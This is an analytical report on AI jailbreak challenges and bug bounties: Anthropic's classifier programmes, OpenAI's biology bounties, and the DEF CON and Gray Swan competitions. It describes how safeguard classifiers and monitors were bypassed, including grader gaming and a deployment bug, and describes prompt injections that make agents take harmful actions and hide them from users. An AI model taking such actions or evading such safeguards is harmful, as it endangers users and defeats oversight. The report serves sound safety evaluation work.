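Anthropic built the classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explanations of household chemicals, for example, and forbids advice on purifying restricted ones. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates and rewords these, puts some into the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results.

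The original design had two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers, so a claim about robustness means little without the refusal rate.

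### The invited programme

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applications, mostly using an AI model's scores for effort, skill and ethics. Of these, 183 were counted as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months, a description of the system's architecture and ten questions about such weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the participant got the system to answer.

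To grade the answers, Anthropic asked a version of the model without safeguards the same questions. A language model used the replies to list the details a useful answer would contain, and a second model counted how many of them an attacker's answer included. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the unguarded replies. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed.

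None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded reply, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports passed the hardest question, while more than 30 passed the easiest.

The full-detail figures are less impressive than they look, because Anthropic paid for answers with half the detail and participants had no financial reason to push for more, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They also concluded that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the listed details. The scores may therefore overstate how much dangerous help people got, and understate what they could have got if the rules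 had rewarded more detail.

One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a bug in Anthropic's deployment that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the fault was not in the classifiers. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but the system that participants attacked was arguably broken, since someone trying to misuse the model would not care which component had failed.

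Anthropic estimated the total hours participants spent from usage logs, calibrated against a survey of 69 participants. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and Anthropic gives the figure as "over 3,000" in its announcements. If participants overstated their hours, all of these figures are too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, compared with the $125 an hour that Schneier considered conservative for a cryptanalyst in 1998.

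The result's biggest weakness is that the prototype was too restrictive to use, since a system that refused everything would survive any challenge of this kind. Anthropic had set the prototype to favour robustness, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had an improved version of the prototype, focused on chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%. It stopped more than 95% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone stopped 14%. But the people in the invited programme had not attacked this version, so their failure to break the prototype is only weak evidence that the new version was secure.

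### The open demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The eight questions were arranged as levels, and participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether they had passed. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count excludes people who tried but never passed the first question.

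Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had done so, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had got past all the security mechanisms. Both statements were fair. Whether the system counted as broken that day depended on whether the win condition was passing all eight levels or finding a universal jailbreak.

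By the end, four individuals or teams had passed every level. Anthropic judged one method universal and another borderline, partly because the winner who used it had to adapt it substantially for some questions. The other two winners combined several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

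The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had got stuck on the last level.

Because people succeeded in the demonstration, it provided an estimate of how long a break takes, which the invited programme could not. Anthropic estimates in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that each winner needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50. This average covers only people who finished within seven days. It excludes anyone who would have needed 200 hours, so it describes the fastest attackers rather than the typical one.

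In May 2025, Anthropic used these figures to argue that its safeguards made misuse much harder. It also warned that the classifiers it was deploying might be less robust than those in the demonstration, because they were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms.

### What changed between the two rounds

| | Invited programme | Open demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By invitation, mostly after an application | Open to anyone |
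| Participants counted | 183 who sent at least 15 queries and met at least 3 blocks | 339 who passed the first question |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten, answered in a written report | Eight, one level at a time |
| Classifiers | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Different classifiers, trained on chemical weapons |
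| Pass mark | Half the score of an unguarded model | A fixed score per question, between 42% and 91% of the unguarded average |
| Feedback | List of passed answers, then usually one retry | Immediate, after each submission |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, with money for partial success | None for two days, then $10,000 for the first to pass all levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
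| Prior information | Description of the architecture | Published paper on the method and on earlier attacks |

Several of these changes could explain why only the open demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. Open entry may have let in someone the selection process had missed. The new classifiers may have been easier to bypass, especially if they refused fewer harmless requests. Participants could also learn from the paper what others had already tried.

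Immediate feedback probably helped participants a lot. Anthropic found that people needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to pass the sixth question, whereas participants in the invited programme usually had one retry per report. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have no grader to check their answers and would have to test an answer by acting on it.

Some changes, such as the shorter time and the higher pass marks on most questions, should have made the demonstration harder. Anthropic made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered. To measure the effect of one, it would have had to keep the others fixed, for example by letting the invited group attack the new classifiers under the old rules.

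The two results could also differ by chance, even if both systems were equally easy to break. If people find universal jailbreaks independently and at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, the rate in the demonstration, a programme of 4,720 hours would still produce none about 28% of the time.

### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the paper, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

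Sharma and colleagues are concerned that a model could enable a non-expert to do what otherwise only an expert could, and they give three reasons for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. A non-expert cannot check scientific claims and so needs a method that works reliably, needs help with most of the many steps in making a weapon, and needs specific instructions rather than general knowledge. In its safeguards report, Anthropic adds that it expects such a project to take weeks or months and involve dozens of queries.

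The paper illustrates this with a simple model in which a person must complete N steps in a row. The chance of completing a step is 95% with fully detailed help and 50% with half the detail. An unguarded model always gives full detail, so the chance of finishing is 0.95^N. Based on the best participant's results, the paper assumes that an attacker gets full detail from the guarded model 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of completing each step is then

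0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of finishing a 50-step process falls from about 8% to about 0.0002%, a factor of about 36,000. The paper's own simulation gives a median factor of about 100,000. For a five-step process, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. On these assumptions, Anthropic's argument is strong for long projects but vulnerable to Willison's objection for short ones.

The model also overstates the benefit for long projects, because in it one failed step ends the whole attempt. Sharma and colleagues recognise that real people can ask again or look elsewhere. Anthropic concedes in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little help. It considers such threats less likely but is uncertain about this.

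The two winners who combined several jailbreaks got detailed answers to all eight questions, so the lack of a universal method did not keep the information from them. Anthropic can reply that each new question took them more work, and that even people who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth. At that rate, 40 questions would take 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, and longer without the grader's feedback. This would slow down someone who had months to work on it, but not necessarily stop them.

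The definition of "universal" also varies. When Anthropic announced the invited programme, it said that a universal jailbreak had to get answers to "a defined number" of harmful questions. The paper defines one as a method that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, but Anthropic publicised the result that nobody had got answers to all ten questions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An organiser that requires answers to every question can therefore report "no universal jailbreak" for an attack that another organiser would count as one.

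Publishing the whole distribution of partial successes, as Sharma and colleagues did, would be better than choosing one cutoff. Public statements usually report only whether an attack met the cutoff. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described a reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 as narrow and non-universal, as Willison noted.

### The 2026 system

Anthropic continued to test its classifiers with invited participants. One programme offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May 2025, after which its participants moved on to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

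*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had found a weakness in the original design, which checked the answer separately from the prompt. Some harmful answers look safe without the question. The new system checks the two together. It first screens every conversation with a probe, a classifier that needs very little computation and uses the numbers Claude computes internally while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer. Anthropic reports that this adds about 1% to the computation required.

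Anthropic also began to count some partial jailbreaks. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by this measure:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions | High-risk per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
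|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The top row shows a later implementation of the design that had survived the invited programme. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in it, which they reported took an average of 27 hours. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the invited programme therefore poorly predicted how the design would perform once it refused far fewer requests and attackers had more experience with it.

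The system with two classifiers in sequence shows how much the participant pool matters. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have recorded that system as unbroken too.

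Specialists seem to do better than large groups. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says his team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has worked with Anthropic on these classifiers, had jailbroken every model it had tested. He says one model took the team around five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A result for one subject should therefore not raise confidence in a model's safeguards generally.

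The final system's headline result was that no participant had found a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on more than five of the eight questions but not all of them, so it must have worked on six or seven. But a footnote in the same paper defines universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries", and the vulnerability seems to meet that definition.

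### One break in 198,000 attempts or 1,736 hours

Anthropic's main measure of the final system's robustness is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which was about 0.005, or one per 198,000 attempts. This rate would be an attacker's chance of success only if each attempt were an independent draw and the attacker made just one.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, averaging about 114 attempts an hour. The successful participant needed 30 hours, or around 3,400 attempts at that pace. Someone who learns from each refusal will do better on later attempts than on the first, and anyone who finds a working attack can reuse it.

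The challenge produced one high-risk vulnerability per 1,736 hours of work. That is about ten months for one person working full time, or one 40-hour week for 43 people. A lone amateur might give up long before then, but the cost would be modest for an organisation that could hire enough skilled people. The successful participant spent 30 hours, which makes the system seem even weaker, but that figure excludes the time spent by everyone who failed, and nobody could have known in advance who would succeed.

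All three figures describe the same event. The rate per attempt is the easiest to distort, because a participant who runs a script can add thousands of nearly identical attempts without trying anything new. Spafford's calculator test had the same flaw, since it included 9,000 additions of zero. Cunningham and colleagues partly guard against this by counting only attempts from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, which removes people who were using their access for something else. The number of hours is harder to inflate by accident, but Anthropic has to estimate it from logs.

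The paper concludes that the final system was the most robust of the four, but finding one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for this. If attempts are comparable across systems and the final system was no more robust than the one with two classifiers in sequence, participants would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one such vulnerability. If it was only as robust as the system with separate classifiers, the chance would have been about 12%.

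The paper also points out that the quickest discovery took longer for the final system than for any of the others. But that system had only one discovery, so its quickest time is also its average, and 30 hours is slightly less than the 33-hour average for the two classifiers in sequence. Anthropic also changed the rules for the two most recent systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The final system may well be the strongest, and it is much cheaper to run, but the challenge results alone do not establish that it is harder to break than its immediate predecessor.

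## OpenAI's biology bug bounties, 2025–2026

Since July 2025, OpenAI has offered bounties for jailbreaks that get its models to answer dangerous questions about biology. Its announcements give only the rules, not whether anyone has won, how many people took part or how long they spent. By contrast, Anthropic published enough about its similar jailbreak challenges for outsiders to dispute its conclusions.

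### The rules of the four programmes

In each programme, OpenAI sets a list of questions that its safeguards should stop the model from answering. Selected researchers look for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer every question. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed within weeks, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the prize and turned the bounty into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

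| Product in scope | Questions | One prompt or several | Top prize | Entry | Dates | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 10, biology and chemistry | One; lower prize for several | $25,000; $10,000 for several prompts | Invitation or application | Testing from 29 July 2025, no end date given | Covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| GPT-5 | 10, biology and chemistry | One; lower prize for several | $25,000; $10,000 for several prompts | Invitation or application | Testing from 16 September 2025, no end date given | Same |
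| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5, biology | One | $25,000, later $50,000 | Invitation or application | Testing from 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Same |
| GPT-5.6, then later models | Not stated | "Universal jailbreak"; number of prompts not stated | $50,000 | Rolling applications | From 9 July 2026, no end date | Non-disclosure agreement |

In all four, OpenAI may also give smaller awards for partial success. By October 2026, OpenAI had replaced its original announcement of the GPT-5.5 bounty with the July text, which mentions neither the five questions nor Codex Desktop.

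### What each change does to the claim

The GPT-5.5 bounty covered only the model in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent, so its result would not directly apply to GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT or in other companies' products, where the safeguards may differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the later model, notes that the company's thresholds for acting against suspicious accounts vary by product. The bounty also excluded GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate model that came out in May. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) places that model in the "High" category for biological and chemical risk, which OpenAI uses for models that could help novices create known threats.

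This restriction is easy to miss in a summary. The heise article *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* first describes the bounty as a search for weaknesses in the safeguards of "ChatGPT 5.5" and only later explains that participants had to use Codex Desktop.

Cutting the list from ten questions to five removed chemistry, so an unbroken result would cover fewer subjects. But it also made the prize easier to win. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would pass all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and all five about 33% (0.8⁵). So if nobody had won, the shorter list would have provided somewhat stronger evidence about the subjects it covered.

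The requirement that one prompt work from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages, is more restrictive. On its natural reading, it excludes attacks that gradually weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation, and attacks that use a different jailbreak for each question. In the first two programmes, a team could win $10,000 for getting all the questions answered with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 rules dropped this prize, so a result of that kind could earn only a discretionary award.

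OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-5.5 bounty also differ on this point. The rules require a single "prompt", but the model's system card describes a single jailbreak "strategy", which could include rewording the prompt for each question. This difference can decide whether an attack wins. It nearly did in Anthropic's open demonstration, where the winner with a universal jailbreak had to adapt it substantially for some questions.

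It makes sense to concentrate on single prompts because OpenAI can easily reproduce them and anyone who obtained one could reuse it. But in the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI expects people seeking weapons to probe persistently for useful biological content and to need tailored help with many steps. Such a person could work through a long conversation or find a new way past the safeguards at each step. Frequent refusals and account bans may make this too difficult, as OpenAI hopes, but a bounty for single prompts does not test whether they do. OpenAI's own jailbreak evaluations of the model do include attackers who adapt and escalate during a conversation.

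From GPT-5 onwards, the rules also required attacks to work "without prompting moderation". OpenAI does not define this phrase, but presumably an attempt fails if it triggers the monitoring around the model. This makes sense if monitoring blocks the answer or leads OpenAI to ban the user. But if the answer arrives before anyone acts, the attacker has the information even though the attempt does not count.

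If OpenAI announced that nobody had won the GPT-5.5 prize, that would support the claim that, between 28 April and 27 July 2026, no accepted participant showed OpenAI one prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions from a clean chat in Codex Desktop without triggering moderation. It would be much weaker evidence that a determined person could not get dangerous help from GPT-5.5.

### The case for vetting and secrecy

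OpenAI has stronger reasons for secrecy in its biology bounties than most companies have in theirs. A successful participant gets answers that OpenAI considers too dangerous to release, so it has to be careful about who takes part. The questions themselves could reveal which steps in making a weapon OpenAI considers most important. Blocking one jailbreak may also leave similar ones working, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw completely before anyone publishes it.

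OpenAI withholds other material on these grounds too. Its GPT-5.6 system card summarises a longer internal report that contains information that could help attackers. The company has also developed four scenarios for novel biological threats, which it shared with selected outside organisations but not the public.

These arguments justify keeping the prompts, questions and answers secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding whether anyone won. OpenAI could publish the number of active participants, their estimated hours and the number of questions the best entry passed, none of which would help anyone reproduce an attack. Anthropic published such figures for a challenge on the same kinds of weapons.

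Disclosing a successful biology jailbreak would add little risk, at least after OpenAI had blocked the attack. The news might encourage attackers by telling them that a jailbreak exists, but the GPT-5.6 system card already states that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. OpenAI has also disclosed successful attacks on its safeguards against cyber misuse, including how long one took to develop.

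### Why silence is not an unbroken result

OpenAI's announcements do not show that any of the four programmes ended without a winner. Someone may have won after signing an agreement not to disclose the win, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem without saying so. If nobody won, so few people may have made a serious attempt that the result would prove very little.

Because of the confidentiality terms, outsiders cannot tell these possibilities apart. If a company would say nothing whether or not somebody won, its silence is not evidence of how secure the system is. At Pwn2Own, by contrast, journalists could report that nobody had attacked Chrome, so readers could tell that its survival was weak evidence of its security.

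OpenAI originally offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. On 9 July, with less than three weeks of testing left, it raised the reward to $50,000. This would have been a little odd if someone had already won, so the prize was probably still unclaimed. But the July announcement offers the money for "a universal jailbreak" rather than the first one, so OpenAI may have decided to pay for more than one.

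A continuing programme also has no closing date after which OpenAI would naturally report a result. OpenAI has promised to tell its researchers, but not the public, about changes in scope. The name "GPT-5.6" covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and only Sol and Terra have a new safeguard that watches the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT while the July versions stayed in use in Codex. To interpret a result, an outsider would need to know which model and release participants attacked, and in which product.

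### What other testers reported

OpenAI's system cards describe tests of the same models by governments, non-profits and private firms. The cards disclose more than the bounty announcements, but most of the detailed findings are about cyber misuse or what the models can do without their safeguards.

| Model | Tester | What they tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber safeguards | Universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work |
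| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Biological knowledge and refusals, with content filters off | Strong knowledge; no systematic test of jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biological capability | No broad increase over a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse |
| GPT-5.5 | Expert red-teamers in OpenAI's testing | Biology safeguards | Got past the model's own refusals, but a classifier caught the serious cases |
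| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber safeguards | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private red-teaming organisations | Universal jailbreaks for cyber and biology | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch |

The UK institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, the institute expected further testing to find more jailbreaks like those it had already reported.

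These results are relevant to biology because GPT-5.6 uses the same basic monitoring design for biology and cyber, but they do not show that its biology safeguards are equally weak. On deliberately difficult test sets, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The institute's testers could also see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and how it classified each attempt, which real attackers cannot. Xander Davies's account of his team's work at the institute suggests that biology safeguards can be much harder to get past than others.

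The most direct evidence on biology comes from the expert red-teamers in OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5.5. Sustained attacks could make the model misbehave, but the classifier flagged the high-priority cases, and the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak the testers had found and verified. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, but blocking known attacks is much easier than resisting new ones. SecureBio, which had not systematically tested for jailbreaks, remained uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

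The results for one model also do not automatically apply to the next. Before any outside monitoring, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of OpenAI's severe biology test prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology requests. The change may well be worthwhile, but it means even a published result for GPT-5.5 would need new evidence before anyone applied it to GPT-5.6.

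### Where other jailbreak reports go

People outside the private programme cannot simply submit a biology jailbreak to OpenAI's general bounties. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for AI safety problems that do not qualify as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs researchers interested in them to its occasional private campaigns. OpenAI may still consider a flaw with a direct path to harm if there is a specific way to fix it.

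Google and Microsoft have set similar limits. When Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report harmful content through the products' feedback tools. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant has excluded prompt injections that affect only the person who typed them, an exclusion that would apply to most jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods found that far more disclosure policies across the industry accept prompt injection than jailbreaks.

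These exclusions can save reviewers a lot of work. For instance, OpenAI's safety bounty specifically rules out reports of rude language and of information that people can easily find with a search engine. But the exclusions also mean that readers can infer almost nothing from the number of paid reports about how many jailbreaks people know of.

Public vulnerability records can also omit jailbreaks. Companies and researchers list many software flaws in a public database under CVE numbers, and outsiders got details of VUPEN's escape from Chrome's sandbox through one such record. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy for assigning these numbers and asks people to report them through dedicated channels. If a participant in the biology bounty finds a jailbreak, the confidentiality agreement keeps it private, and OpenAI has no reason under its CVE policy to create a public record later.

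The maximum prizes also differ. Quinn puts the safety bounty's maximum at $7,500, while a biology jailbreak earns at most $50,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the separate bounty for software flaws now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding, before bonuses. Most software flaws earn far less than that, so the comparison is rough, but someone with skills in both fields may have better uses for their time than the biology bounty.

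### Who takes part, and for how long

At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, a one-in-ten chance of winning $25,000 justifies only 20 hours of work, and the increase to $50,000 raises this to 40. The four winners of Anthropic's open demonstration needed about 50 hours each on average. An expert who expected similar work and similar odds would therefore need a reason besides the prize money to enter.

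For many security researchers, that other reason is reputation, but the confidentiality terms bar participants from publishing what they find. Some will take part anyway because they are concerned about biological weapons or enjoy the problem. Doubling the prize may not bring in much more work if the HackerOne estimate, that bounty size has a small effect, also holds here.

Effort also tends to fall after a programme opens. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) found that the probability of finding bugs in HackerOne programmes fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. New programmes drew researchers away from older ones, even though bugs found later paid more on average. If finds follow this pattern, the total after time t grows as t^0.6, so about half of the finds in a 13-week programme like the one for GPT-5.5 would come in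 the first 30 days.

A jailbreak bounty may not follow the same curve, because it pays mainly for one rare success rather than many separate bugs. Still, participants whose usual methods have failed have little reason to stay. OpenAI's rolling admissions should bring in new people, and each new model gives earlier participants a reason to return. The company's software bounty does more to keep people testing, by paying bonuses to loyal researchers and extra for work on new features. Even so, a biology programme open for a year may receive much less than four times the effort of one open for three months.

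Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, so organisers benefit from attracting many people with different skills. Vetting makes this harder. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, which may deter a talented amateur without a recognised employer or public record. Those it accepts are probably more skilled than the average member of an open crowd, and the UK institute's results show how much a few specialists can do in six hours. To interpret a report that nobody had won, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI had attracted people of that calibre and how long they kept trying.

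## Large open competitions to attack AI systems

Hundreds or thousands of people enter large open competitions to attack AI systems. The organisers count a single policy violation as a break and publish the totals, whereas OpenAI chooses who takes part in its biology bounties and does not announce the outcomes. In the biggest open competitions, participants have broken every model, so the organisers report how often attacks succeeded.

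### DEF CON, 2023

The first big event of this kind took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. CyberScoop described it as probably the largest public red-teaming exercise until then, in a field with few standards. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, more than 2,200 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 community college students. In short timed sessions, they chose from 21 set challenges. KQED described a game board that offered 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. The organisers wanted to open red-teaming to people who might use AI very differently from those who know it well.

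Participants sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about 75 messages and eight conversations each. Spread evenly across the eight models, that would have been about 104 conversations for each pairing of model and challenge. This is enough to find failures that many ordinary users would run into, including some that a company's own testers might not think of, but far too little to find an attack that takes one person dozens of hours to develop, as the successful attacks in Anthropic's open demonstration did. Surviving one of the DEF CON challenges would therefore have shown mainly that beginners couldn't break a model quickly.

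OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) introduces the organisers' report, which covers information integrity, privacy and societal harm. ITPro Today noted that the report leaves open how common failures in these areas are, and whether some of them are just the tool working as intended. The format could hardly have measured how common they are, because participants earned points for causing failures.

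In 2024 the organisers changed the win condition. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants now had to find flaws that the model card, a document describing what a model is supposed to do, did not cover, rather than one-off jailbreaks.

### Gray Swan's competitions

The security company Gray Swan has run most of the large competitions since then. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 since September 2024, covering 147 models, with over $1 million in prizes. The earliest one targeted chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that some open models had been broken within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day.

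In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long competition to attack AI agents. Each of its 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a policy. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. An automated judge assessed each submission, and experts at the institute heard appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants repeatedly broke every model in every scenario. The success rate still varied considerably by model, from 1.47% of chats with the most robust, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.49% with the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B (Gray Swan, 2025).

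A later competition covered only indirect prompt injections, which are placed in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants again broke every model. To win, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user in its final answer.

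| Competition | Models | Scenarios | Participants | Attempts | Breaks | Breaks per attempt, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, September–October 2024 | 25 | Not given | 631 | 100,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Agents, March–April 2025 | 22 | 44 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 1.47% to 6.49% |
| Indirect prompt injection, late 2025 | 13 | 41 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 0.5% to 8.5% |
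| Hazard Hunt, 16–27 November 2026 | 24 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.3% to 11.4% |

The figures for 2024 come from Gray Swan's own summary. In Hazard Hunt, the newest competition, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest. Even GPT-6.1 Terra had an attack success rate above zero, so every model was broken in this competition too.

The prompt injection competition now runs regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan opened a larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

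The rates in the table do not show whether models have improved, because the scenarios and win conditions changed each time. They are more useful for comparing models within one competition. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped to analyse the prompt injection data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the sharp differences between models can help users judge the risks of adopting each one.

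### How a low rate becomes a likely break

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 0.1% and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one break is about 63%. The same calculation for some of the published rates gives:

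| Breaks per attempt | Chance of a break in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (example) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Based on these figures, a robust model offers real protection against an attacker who stops after ten attempts but very little against one who can make a thousand.

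Real attempts are not independent, which can make a break more or less likely than the formula suggests. A break is less likely if the successes are concentrated in a few weak spots. For example, if one scenario in ten has a break rate of 1% and the other nine cannot be broken, the average rate is still 0.1%. But someone who makes 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario has only about a 10% chance of a break, compared with the 63% the formula gives.

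Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it about 60 times, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The other 24 stayed unbroken, even though the competition's headline was that every model had failed. If the breaks had fallen at random, only about seven scenarios would have stayed unbroken. The 24 unbroken results are fairly weak evidence of security, because attempts spread evenly would have come to only about 320 per scenario, and participants could choose where to spend their time.

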